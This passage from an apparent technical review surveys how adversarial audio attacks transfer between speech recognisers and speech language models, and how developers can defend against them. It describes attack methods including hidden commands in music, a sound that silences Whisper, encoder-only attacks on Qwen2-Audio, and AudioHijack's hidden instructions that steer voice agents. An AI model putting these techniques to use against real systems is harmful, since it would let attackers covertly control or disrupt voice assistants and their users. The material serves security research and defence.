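Jin and colleagues found that lower layers helped attacks transfer more than higher ones, and that the benefit shrank with depth. They had expected the opposite, because higher layers are closer to words and meaning. They suggest that lower layers capture general patterns in the spectrum and waveform, while higher layers become specific to each model. If so, what the models share that helps an attacker is mostly basic acoustic detail.

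A change in the lower layers can still damage the higher ones. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, the similarity between HuBERT's clean and perturbed features was 0.88 at the input to the transformer and 0.08 at its last layer. That attack transferred well although it targeted the encoders' semantic representations, which Jin and colleagues' result would suggest is a poor choice. However, it combined several encoders, so a perturbation that exploited the peculiarities of just one would have gained little from the others.

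## Do attacks transfer to Whisper and to speech language models?

Whisper is a useful test case because the proposed explanations make different predictions about it.

| Explanation for low transfer | Whisper's design | Prediction for targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs discard detail | Mel filters, but no cosine transform or truncation | Easier than with MFCCs if truncation was the obstacle, otherwise little change |
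| Recurrence | None | Easier than between LSTM recognisers |
| Large lexicon and long output | Whole sentences in many languages | Hard, above all for long target phrases |
| Many output units | Over 50,000 word pieces | Unclear, since a phrase takes fewer choices but each has more alternatives |
| Too little feature overlap without self-supervised pretraining | Trained only on transcribed audio | Hard, even between two Whisper models |

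The last prediction is uncertain. Olivier and colleagues argue that self-supervised models learn many cues because their training task is hard. Transcribing 680,000 hours of varied audio is also hard, so Whisper may have learned most of the same cues without pretraining.

### Targeted attacks: a command inside a song

The best evidence of targeted transfer to Whisper comes from ZQ-Attack, which hides a spoken command in a song. Fang and colleagues made the examples on two small Conformers and two small convolutional recognisers, none of them closely related to Whisper. They tested ten commands and required the transcription to match the command exactly.

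| Victim | WER on clean LibriSpeech | Commands that worked | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 5.0% | 10 of 10 | 17.9 dB |
| Whisper small | 3.4% | 10 of 10 | 20.8 dB |
| Whisper medium | 2.9% | 10 of 10 | 23.4 dB |
| Whisper large | 2.7% | 10 of 10 | 23.7 dB |
| Whisper large-v3 | not stated | 10 of 10 | 23.5 dB |

OpenAI's transcription service, which ran Whisper large-v2 at the time, was no harder to attack. In a second test with 20 new commands and a single song, all 20 commands worked on it, at an average of 26 dB.

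Whisper's large vocabulary did not visibly protect it. Apart from the base model, the Whisper models were about as easy to fool as the Conformers (21 to 25 dB) and easier than the convolutional recognisers (13 to 17 dB). Command length also mattered little, at least up to seven words. "I have a secret to tell you" worked at 27 dB on all four commercial services, while the shorter "turn off the fan" needed a louder perturbation (15 to 20 dB).

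The result also counts against Olivier and colleagues' claim that self-supervised pretraining is necessary in both the surrogate and the victim. Whisper had none, and the surrogates were ordinary supervised recognisers. But the two attacks are quite different. Olivier and colleagues had to replace one spoken sentence with another, whereas ZQ-Attack adds a command to music, starting from synthetic speech of that command.

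That starting point makes the trend in the table hard to interpret. The large model needed about half the perturbation amplitude that the base model did. If some of the quiet voice survives the optimisation, a more accurate model may recognise it more easily, and part of the "attack" would then be correct transcription of faint speech. Playing Whisper the same voice at the same volume without optimisation would show how large that part is, but the paper's main experiments don't include this control.

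The listening test suggests that the voice is mostly hidden. Through laptop speakers, listeners judged 72% of the examples to be noisy and 15% to contain background speech. Even after a second hearing, they recognised only 4% of the commands, compared with 23% over headphones.

Fang and colleagues give a success rate per recording, rather than per command, only for a test in which they played the audio to Siri and Alexa. In that test, an average of 6.6 out of 10 examples per command worked within three attempts, at a louder 15.8 dB.

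### Targeted attacks: silencing Whisper

An attack between Whisper models gave the opposite result. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output nothing when placed before speech. Its amplitude never exceeds 2% of the maximum, and it probably sounds like static. The sound causes the model's first output to be the special marker that normally ends a transcription. The attack is targeted because it succeeds only if the transcription is empty.

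A separate attack sound was trained for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. Each sound made its model output no text for more than 97% of the LibriSpeech recordings not used to train it, while a random sound of the same kind had no effect.

The attack did not transfer between Whisper models, even though they share the same design, front end and word pieces. The sound made for the tiny model had a 0.0% success rate on base, small and medium, as did the sound made for medium on the three smaller models. The transcriptions were as long as before. A change of task could also weaken the attack on the model it was made for. When medium translated speech into English instead of transcribing it, its sound silenced it on only 11% to 51% of recordings, depending on the language.

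Target length cannot explain the failure, because the attack has to control only one output token. If transfer depended mainly on how much of the output an attack has to control, this attack should have transferred better than one that targets a seven-word command.

Raina and colleagues think the reason is that the end marker has no sound of its own. Every recogniser has to learn the sound of a word like "zoo", which people pronounce similarly, but each model has its own arbitrary set of sounds that happen to trigger the end marker.

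They tested this idea on the models' output layers, where each token has a vector and the model picks the token whose vector best matches the decoder's state. For each pair of models, they measured how much the marker's position relative to ordinary words differed between the two. They reasoned that a shared silencing sound should exist if this difference is no more than two standard deviations above the average for ordinary words.

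The measure did not predict their own results well. Four of the six pairs of multilingual models met the condition, yet no sound transferred within any of these pairs. When they optimised a single sound on several English-only models at once, they found one that silenced both tiny and base and another that silenced both tiny and medium, although neither pair met the condition. These successes are not transfer, since the attack used the gradients of every model it silenced. The explanation may still be right, but the positions of the vectors are weak evidence for it.

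It fits the contrast with ZQ-Attack. Whisper and the surrogates have all learned to recognise the sound of a spoken command, but the end marker has no such sound for the attacker to use. This also agrees with Chen and colleagues' view that transfer depends on whether the perturbation resembles natural speech.

*Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes a related universal attack that makes Whisper translate speech when the user has asked for a transcription. No one appears to have published a test of whether audio crafted to make one Whisper model output a sentence of the attacker's choice also works on another. That would be the closest equivalent of the test on nine DeepSpeech models, and the available results give little basis for predicting the outcome.

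### Untargeted attacks: noise that Whisper ignores

Most other transfer experiments with Whisper are untargeted. Their successes do not contradict the 2022 findings, which concern targeted attacks.

The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken*, which barely affected Whisper, targets live speech, where the attacker cannot know the next words. A network takes the first one to four seconds of a recording and produces noise for a later three-second stretch. It also receives a transcript of the opening and a language model's prediction of how the sentence continues. In the strongest setting, the network with this text raised the WER of the surrogate, wav2vec 2.0, from 2% to 36%, compared with 15% for the same network without any text.

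The noise had an SNR of 20 dB, which means its amplitude was a tenth of the speech's. The paper reports no listening test. It measures success by WER over the whole recording, which understates the damage to the three seconds attacked. When the best examples made on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's overall WER to 19%, the median WER within those three seconds was 56%.

The small Whisper model, which differs from both surrogates in design and training, had a WER of about 4% on the clean recordings. Four versions of the attack, each tried in 12 settings, raised the WER to between 4.4% and 4.6% on average, and never above 5.3%. The median WER within the attacked stretch was zero in all 48 combinations of version and setting.

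The paper attributes this to Whisper's architecture, because three changes to the attack did not help: making the noise on HuBERT instead of wav2vec 2.0, giving the network a transcript of the words under attack, and using one fixed noise for every recording.

But all four versions used a surrogate with self-supervised pretraining, character outputs and CTC, so the experiment can't show whether the victim resists transfer in general or just differs from these two surrogates. Whisper's input also included clean speech before and after the noise, and its encoder processes 30 seconds at once. The paper names this as a possible cause. Covering the whole recording with noise would have tested it.

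### Untargeted attacks: rebuilt speech

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* went in the other direction, using the small Whisper model as the surrogate. Its attack takes features of the speech from WavLM, a self-supervised model, changes them by up to a tenth of their overall size, and rebuilds the speech from them instead of adding noise.

On 999 LibriSpeech recordings, these examples raised the surrogate's WER from 5% to 75% and that of the large Whisper model, a close relative, to 53%. Two different models, recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, reached 40% and 42%. Any transcription error again counted as success, so these figures don't measure whether an attacker could choose the words.

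The changes were hard to hear. Ten volunteers could not tell the altered recording from the original in 86% of pairs, and when they heard altered recordings without the originals, they noticed no significant distortion in 92% of them. Their own transcriptions had a WER of 5.5%, so the speech was still easy to understand. SNR would be of little use here, because rebuilding a waveform can change every sample without changing how it sounds.

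Rebuilding the speech does only a little damage by itself. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%. They do not report this control separately for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

The attack used two pretrained models. Whisper, the surrogate, supplied the loss on the transcription, and WavLM determined which changes to the audio were easy to make. WavLM's training is closely related to HuBERT's, so a small step in WavLM's features may correspond to a change that also affects HuBERT. WavLM could therefore account for much of the transfer from Whisper to the two self-supervised recognisers. Repeating the attack with features from a model trained only on transcribed speech would show how much WavLM contributes.

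The ordinary noise attacks in the same study support that suspicion. They were made on the small Whisper model, and most of them left the WER of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 close to its level on clean speech. *Hearing the Unspoken* found the same in the opposite direction, so quiet added noise seems to transfer poorly both ways between Whisper and these models.

Attacks with louder noise can transfer to Whisper. Jin and colleagues made adversarial examples on DeepSpeech 2, a recurrent recogniser with CTC, and tested them on Whisper large-v3, which has a different design and training. They used 200 LibriSpeech recordings and counted an attack as successful if more than half the characters in the transcription were wrong. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 30% of recordings. When they also made the audio's low-level features more similar to those of a recording of the target phrase, the rate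 doubled to 60%.

These perturbations were plainly audible. The SNR was about 9 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was more than a third of the speech's, and an automatic quality measure rated the audio 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. A quieter attack, at 13 to 15 dB, succeeded on 11% of recordings without the extra loss and 42% with it.

| Study | Surrogate | Victim | Change to the audio | Victim's WER after the attack |
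|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper small | Noise over three seconds, 20 dB | 4.4% |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | HuBERT | Whisper small | Noise over three seconds, 20 dB | 4.4% |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Whisper small | Whisper large | Rebuilt speech, hard to hear | 53% |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Whisper small | HuBERT | Rebuilt speech, hard to hear | 40% |
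| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Whisper small | wav2vec 2.0 | Rebuilt speech, hard to hear | 42% |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper large-v3 | Noise, 9 dB | 51% |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSpeech 2, with the extra loss | Whisper large-v3 | Noise, 9 dB | 77% |

Jin and colleagues show that a CTC surrogate can produce untargeted errors on Whisper, so *Hearing the Unspoken* did not find a general barrier between CTC models and models like Whisper. The noise at 9 dB has about 3.6 times the relative amplitude of noise at 20 dB. It also covers the whole recording, so Whisper has no clean speech to use as context.

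It is uncertain how much of the damage came from transfer, because Jin and colleagues don't report a control with random noise or an ordinary second voice at the same volume. A second voice would be the more useful control, since their method makes the audio more like a recording of another sentence. They built the attack around a target phrase but measured only errors against the original text, so the results don't show whether Whisper ever transcribed the target.

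### Speech language models

A speech language model connects an audio encoder, which processes the sound, to a large language model, so that users can ask questions or give instructions aloud. Developers often reuse a public encoder, so an attacker may have an exact copy of it even if the language model is secret.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested how far that gets an attacker. Their victim was Qwen2-Audio, which uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3, and they used no gradients from its language model. For each of three commands, they computed one perturbation that could be added to any recording. The perturbation makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a synthetic voice speaking the command:

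> loss = average over frames t of (1 − cos(A_t, B_t))

Here A_t is the encoder's vector for frame t of the altered recording and B_t is its vector for the same frame of the spoken command. The loss is zero when A_t and B_t point in the same direction at every frame.

The attack was targeted and counted as successful only if the output exactly matched the command. Its average success rate across several speech datasets was 73% to 93%, depending on the command. It changed no sample by more than 2% of full amplitude, which Ziv and colleagues describe as perceptually subtle.

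By contrast, Olivier and Raj's targeted attack through a CTC output layer hardly transferred between two LSTM recognisers with an identical encoder. A likely reason is that the CTC loss only requires encoder vectors that one particular output layer maps to the target. Ziv and colleagues instead imitated the encoder vectors of real speech, which any decoder trained on that encoder should be able to decode.

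Their surrogate and victim had the same encoder, so the result does not show transfer between separately trained encoders. It does show that keeping the language model secret gives little protection if the encoder is public. If a developer fine-tuned the encoder, the situation would be closer to the fine-tuned copies that Nafez and colleagues study.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test of transfer between two models that share an encoder but have different language models. The attack, AudioHijack, hides instructions in audio to make a voice agent misbehave. The researchers made examples on Voxtral-Mini, an open Mistral model with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and tried them on the commercial Voxtral-Small, whose language model has 24 billion parameters. Some of the misbehaviour transferred,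 but it was difficult to make the larger model output an exact link.

That fits the idea that more precise targets transfer less well. The paper also describes its attack as transferring between different architectures, but only the language models differed in architecture, not the audio encoders. Its other two commercial victims, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, were hosted versions of the same models that the attacker used locally. For all three victims, the researchers chose 50 examples of each misbehaviour that had already worked on the surrogate, so the success rates exclude attacks that failed there.

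Attacks seem to transfer much worse to models with a different encoder. *SoundBreak* tested untargeted attacks on models that answer questions about video and sound. On VideoLLaMA2, an attack on the encoder's output succeeded on 89% of one set of questions, while an attack on the model's final answer succeeded on 10%. But perturbations made on one of these models largely failed on others with different architectures.

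*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) exploits the same kind of reuse, in this case of CLAP, a public encoder that matches sounds with written descriptions. Attacks made on CLAP alone affected systems built on it, without any queries to those systems. The attacker chooses a concept for the system to recognize in the audio, which is a looser target than an exact sentence.

Much less is known about transfer between speech language models with unrelated encoders. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes universal sounds that control Qwen2-Audio, but the attack needs the model's weights. The paper leaves attacks without that access to future work and warns that they may perform very differently.

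### Commercial recognisers since 2025

Recent tests on commercial recognisers have mostly been untargeted. Jin and colleagues also sent their examples to Alibaba and iFlytek, again counting an attack as successful when more than half the characters were wrong. The Carlini-Wagner examples succeeded on 13% of recordings for Alibaba and 26% for iFlytek, and the extra loss raised these rates to 39% and 62%. Alibaba's service was harder to disrupt than Whisper large-v3, although ZQ-Attack had succeeded with all ten of its commands on both.

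The two results need not conflict. ZQ-Attack used four surrogates and music, while Jin and colleagues used one surrogate and had to disrupt clear speech. Alibaba may also have changed its recogniser between the two tests. Fang and colleagues suspected such an update when an older attack failed completely on the same service.

*IO-RAE* (2026) presents a perturbation that protects privacy by hiding speech from a recogniser, and that the owner can later remove. The researchers chose 50 recordings that Google's speech service transcribed correctly. With the perturbation added, the service missed the key content of all 50, and it recognised the speech again after they removed it. The attack never failed in these 50 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. This measure of success is also easier to meet than a high WER over the whole transcript, because an attack can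 hide a name or a number by changing a few words.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* has a similar purpose. It optimises a perturbation towards a target text on the surrogate, but counts any wrong transcription by the victim as a success. Its use of a targeted loss is therefore not evidence of targeted transfer.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* extends untargeted testing to recognisers built on language models. The systems attacked include Alibaba's open Qwen3-ASR, the commercial services iFlytek and Doubao, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Gemini is a general assistant that might summarise or reason about a recording, so the researchers instructed it to transcribe the audio exactly as recorded. With a looser instruction, such a model might repair damaged words from context or replace them with fluent guesses, so its WER under attack depends partly on the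 prompt.

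## Can a developer reduce transfer by design or by training?

Abdullah and colleagues were optimistic about defence because, apart from input type, the factors that lowered transfer in their ablation also make a recogniser more accurate. They wrote that real systems will therefore keep these factors and remain hard to attack. They suggested that designers of image classifiers could use the same features, and that developers could protect speaker recognition systems by also checking what the person says.

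### Components that developers keep or drop

The claim about accuracy holds for the output. A general-purpose recogniser has to output sequences, recognise many words and handle long sentences. The task determines these properties, so a developer can't increase them to improve security. Some products reduce them. A device that accepts only a dozen short commands is similar to the ablation's nine-word recogniser, where targeted attacks often transferred.

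MFCCs and recurrence are optional. The digit recogniser was about as accurate without either, and most developers of large recognisers have dropped both.

A developer who added MFCCs or a recurrent encoder to Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 would have to retrain much of the model and would lose much of the benefit of starting from a public one. Recurrence may also reduce accuracy. In Olivier and Raj's comparison on LibriSpeech, the LSTM encoder-decoder made about a fifth more errors than the transformer.

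Adopting recurrent layers or MFCCs as a defence against transfer would be hard to justify today. Plain targeted attacks already failed to transfer between copies of wav2letter, which has no recurrent layer, so recurrence could not have reduced transfer further there. ZQ-Attack, the attack that does transfer to modern recognisers, has no published result on an open model with a recurrent encoder. Using MFCCs would also keep the kind of hand-designed front end that signal-processing attacks exploit.

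The closest test for other domains is the ablation's experiment with images of handwritten digits. Far fewer targeted attacks transferred through the speech pipeline than between ordinary image networks, and accuracy was almost the same. The two experiments differed in other ways, though, so the pipeline may not explain the whole drop in transfer. Handwritten digits are also easy to recognize, and a front end designed for speech would probably make photographs much harder to classify.

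Having a system spell out a label may also change only how it fails. A targeted attack would fail if the label came out misspelt, but the system would still have misread the picture.

### A text check for speaker recognition

The proposed text check works in two stages. A speech recogniser first checks that the person said the right phrase. If they did, a second model checks the voice. Abdullah and colleagues expected targeted attacks to fail at the first stage.

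An attacker can avoid that stage by saying the phrase. *QFA2SR* tested this on systems that require a set phrase. An impostor recorded the phrase, and the attack changed only which speaker the system recognised. The attacker also had recordings of the target speaker saying other things. The perturbation rarely altered the recognised words, since the attack didn't target them.

The team optimised each recording on four surrogate speaker models while randomly adding echo and noise, dropping short stretches of sound and changing the speed. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on Microsoft's service and 66% on the Chinese company Jingdong's, compared with 13% and 12% for a basic iterative attack. When the recordings were played through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres away, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on Google Assistant, 46% on Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. The perturbations were fairly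 loud, at about 12 dB below the speech, or a quarter of its amplitude, but most listeners still judged that the voice was not the target's.

The same attack should pass both stages of the proposed combination of a recogniser and a separate voice model, although these systems don't match that design exactly. A text check would be more useful if the system chose a new phrase each time. The attacker in these experiments knew the phrase in advance and needed 300 optimisation steps, which would be harder to run during a live exchange.

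### A private copy of a public model

Design choices reduce transfer least when a developer fine-tunes a public model, because the attacker can download a surrogate with the same architecture, front end and output units. Abdullah and colleagues had suspected that this kind of relationship between surrogate and target explained the iFlytek result. Nafez and colleagues measured it directly for untargeted attacks.

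They fine-tuned four public models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic: Whisper-medium, the faster Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, a Meta model that covers more than 1,000 languages. For each language, they fine-tuned each model on about 30 hours of speech from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The attacker computed each perturbation on the public model, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and never queried the private one. The table gives WER averaged over the three languages.

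| Model | Output units | Private model, clean speech | Private model, attacked | Public model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Over 50,000 word pieces | 15.6% | 93.4% | 143.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | Over 50,000 word pieces | 15.7% | 83.4% | 148.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Characters | 18.3% | 100.4% | 114.7% |
| MMS | Characters | 15.9% | 93.1% | 137.4% |

Across all twelve combinations, the attack raised the private models' WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning made the increase in WER only about a third smaller than the increase the same perturbations caused in the public models.

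Loudness doesn't explain the result. A babble of voices mixed in at 15 dB, with about 16 times the power of the adversarial noise, raised the WER of three fine-tuned Polish models by only 3 to 10 points. Automatic measures rated the attacked speech as highly intelligible, with a faint hiss in the pauses, but the paper reports no listening test.

More training data hardly reduced the models' vulnerability to attack. Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on recordings from the Polish parliament, testing them at intervals from 30 to 1,000 hours of data. Accuracy on clean speech kept improving, but the word error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

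### Why a large vocabulary doesn't help

A private model starts with the public model's weights, so the cosine between their gradients is 1 at first. Fine-tuning then lowers the cosine, but evidently not by much.

Nafez and colleagues describe what remains as a set of "fundamental" perturbations that harm both models. They define these as the perturbations whose effect survives fine-tuning, so the term doesn't explain why the effect survives. Measuring the cosine at each stage of fine-tuning would show how quickly the models diverge.

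The number of output units made no visible difference. Whisper-medium has more than a thousand times as many as MMS, yet the two had almost the same word error rate under attack. In an untargeted attack, a larger vocabulary only increases the number of wrong transcripts that count as a success.

The vocabulary may affect the kind of error a model makes. The wav2vec 2.0 and MMS models tended to break words into misspelt fragments near the damaged sound. Whisper's decoder, which relies on its own earlier output, repeated itself or wrote fluent sentences unrelated to the audio. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit thanking the audience for watching, and a reader could not tell from that transcript that anything had gone wrong.

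The study did not test targeted attacks, which would probably transfer less often. However, targeted attacks transferred partially between Olivier and Raj's wav2vec 2.0 models that shared an encoder, which suggests that they remain a risk.

### Training against the attacker's surrogate

The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning. At every training step, the developer computes a perturbation that harms the current model, then trains the model to transcribe the altered recording correctly. This is demanding because the model has to resist the most harmful perturbations, including those that only someone with its private weights could find.

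An attacker who has only public models is more predictable, so *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains image classifiers on perturbations made against a few fixed public models. On ImageNet, its classifier kept about 62% accuracy under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, compared with 36% for the best conventional adversarially trained model. Its accuracy on clean images was only about 2 points lower than that of an undefended classifier. However, an attacker with access to the weights could reduce the accuracy of a model defended in this way to zero.

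Nafez and colleagues apply the idea to speech and use the first-order approximation to explain why it should work. Write g for the gradient of the private model's loss, u for the direction that most increases the public model's loss, and ε for the size of the perturbation. Then the two kinds of training minimise, on average,

> ordinary adversarial fine-tuning: loss on clean speech + ε · ‖g‖
>
> training against the public model: loss on clean speech + ε · (g · u)

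Training against the public model only has to make the loss less steep along u, the direction this attacker will use, whereas ordinary adversarial fine-tuning has to make it less steep in every direction. Training against the public model can do this by turning the private model's gradient away from the public model's, which lowers the cosine between the two but can leave the private model sensitive in other directions.

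The full method, TransferBreaker, adds two more parts. With their default settings, its loss is

> ℓ(f(x), y) + 4 · ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² / d

Here x is a recording, y is its correct transcript, and f is the private model. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean speech, and the second trains it to transcribe the altered recording.

With probability one half, δ is a perturbation made against the frozen public model. Otherwise, it is built in ten optimisation steps from a mixture of the public and private models' gradients. The mixture starts almost entirely with the public model's gradient and ends with equal weight on each. These mixed perturbations are meant to cover weaknesses that the private model shares with other models descended from the same public one.

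In the third term, h(x + δ) is the private encoder's output for the altered recording, h₀(x) is the frozen public encoder's output for the clean one, and d is the number of values compared. The term penalises the private encoder when a perturbation moves its output away from the public encoder's clean output. Using the private model's own clean output as the reference also helped, but less. Whisper-medium's WER under attack in Polish was 28.4% without the term, 26.6% with its own reference and 24.2% with the public one.

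### What the defence gains and costs

Across the four models and three languages, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning lowered WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, and the full method lowered it to 27.8%. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars, because repeated training would have cost too much, but the 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance, since the full method did better in all twelve combinations.

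On clean speech, the full method raised WER from 16.4% to 18.9%, or about 15% more errors, while ordinary adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 20.3%. The public models averaged 24.5% before any fine-tuning, so the defence loses nearly a third of what fine-tuning gained. The increase varies a lot. WER rose by 0.1 points for Whisper-large-v3-turbo in Portuguese, but it rose from 12.2% to 16.8% for wav2vec 2.0 in Polish, which lost most of its improvement over the public model.

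Training also takes longer. For Whisper-medium, one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 0.4 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.9 with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 5.2 with the full method. Four passes with the full method take about 21 hours on a single consumer graphics card, which many organisations could manage. The finished model runs as fast as before.

On the Polish Whisper-medium, eight attacks, including several designed to transfer well, produced WERs between 22.5% and 26.0%, so the defence does not seem to depend on one weak test attack.

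### An attacker who copies the defence

With the published code, an attacker can apply the same defence to the public model and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues did this with a different speech dataset of audiobook recordings. The next table averages the Polish and Portuguese results over Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS.

| Training of the private model | WER, clean speech | WER, attack made on the public model | WER, attack made on a copy of the defence |
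|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not stated |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Public-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, with the encoder term | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Public-model and mixed perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| Full method | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Against the copying attacker, the full method had a WER of 37% to 49%, depending on the model and language. It beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning by only about 2 points, a gap small enough that another training run might reverse it. The mixed perturbations account for nearly all the improvement over training on public-model perturbations alone. They also make the model somewhat weaker against the simpler attack, so a developer expecting only that attack would do better without them.

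Expecting only that attack would be risky. An attacker can copy the defence with some transcribed speech and about a day on one graphics card, so the higher WERs are the safer guide for anyone facing a determined opponent. Sitawarin and colleagues give a similar warning about their own defence, which assumes that the attacker cannot train a surrogate.

Keeping a model secret still gives some protection. For Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0, the copying attacker caused an average WER of 45%. This rose to 49% with a surrogate trained on the victim's own data, with only the random seed changed, and to 58% with direct access to the private weights. Hiding only the final weights therefore reduced the average WER from 58% to 49%.

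All these attacks were made on the private model itself, the public model it was derived from, or related models. A defended Whisper might still be vulnerable to perturbations made on an unrelated public recogniser. In *PubDef*, the defence carried over well to public models it had not trained against, losing at most 8 points, but the choice of training surrogates mattered. On CIFAR-10, the defence lost about 30 points when one particular type of surrogate was left out. There is no comparable test for speech recognition.

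### Cleaning or rejecting the audio

Some defences process the recording before transcription, without changing the recogniser. Nafez and colleagues tested two of them on transferred attacks, an ordinary speech denoiser called CleanUNet and a diffusion purifier. The purifier adds noise to the recording, then uses a generative model to rebuild clean speech. The table shows WER for Whisper-medium.

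| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| Full method | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The denoiser removes some of the damage and has little downside, so it could be worth using where retraining is impossible. The purifier more than doubled the errors on clean speech, which rules it out for most uses. These results may overstate how well both defenses work, since the attacker did not try to evade them.

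Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in speaker recognition. One system they attacked rejected 10% of attacked recordings and accepted 97% of genuine ones. Reducing the audio's sampling rate raised the rejection rate for attacks to 89% but lowered the acceptance rate for genuine recordings to 45%. With gentler processing, such as averaging neighbouring samples, the system still accepted most genuine recordings but stopped almost none of the attacks.

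They also tested detectors that try to tell a live voice from a loudspeaker. The best one caught 80% of the attacks played aloud but wrongly flagged 21% of genuine voices. It caught only 11% of attacks sent as audio files, which contain no trace of a loudspeaker. For speech recognition, a detector that compares the transcripts of several recognisers had already failed against ZQ-Attack.

### Measuring the risk before release

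A developer can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose choosing some surrogates that resemble the developer's model and some that don't. They measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. For image networks, they suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and scores below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They suggest using at least one surrogate from each group, and preferably five or more in total.

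The proposal includes no experiments, and its thresholds may not suit speech, but its principle is easy to apply to a fine-tuned recogniser. The developer could start with the obvious similar surrogate, the public model that was fine-tuned, and then use a copy trained with the same defence on other data. Adding an unrelated recogniser would fill the gap that Nafez and colleagues left. A targeted attack on each surrogate would show whether an outsider could make the developer's recogniser output chosen words as well as cause transcription errors.
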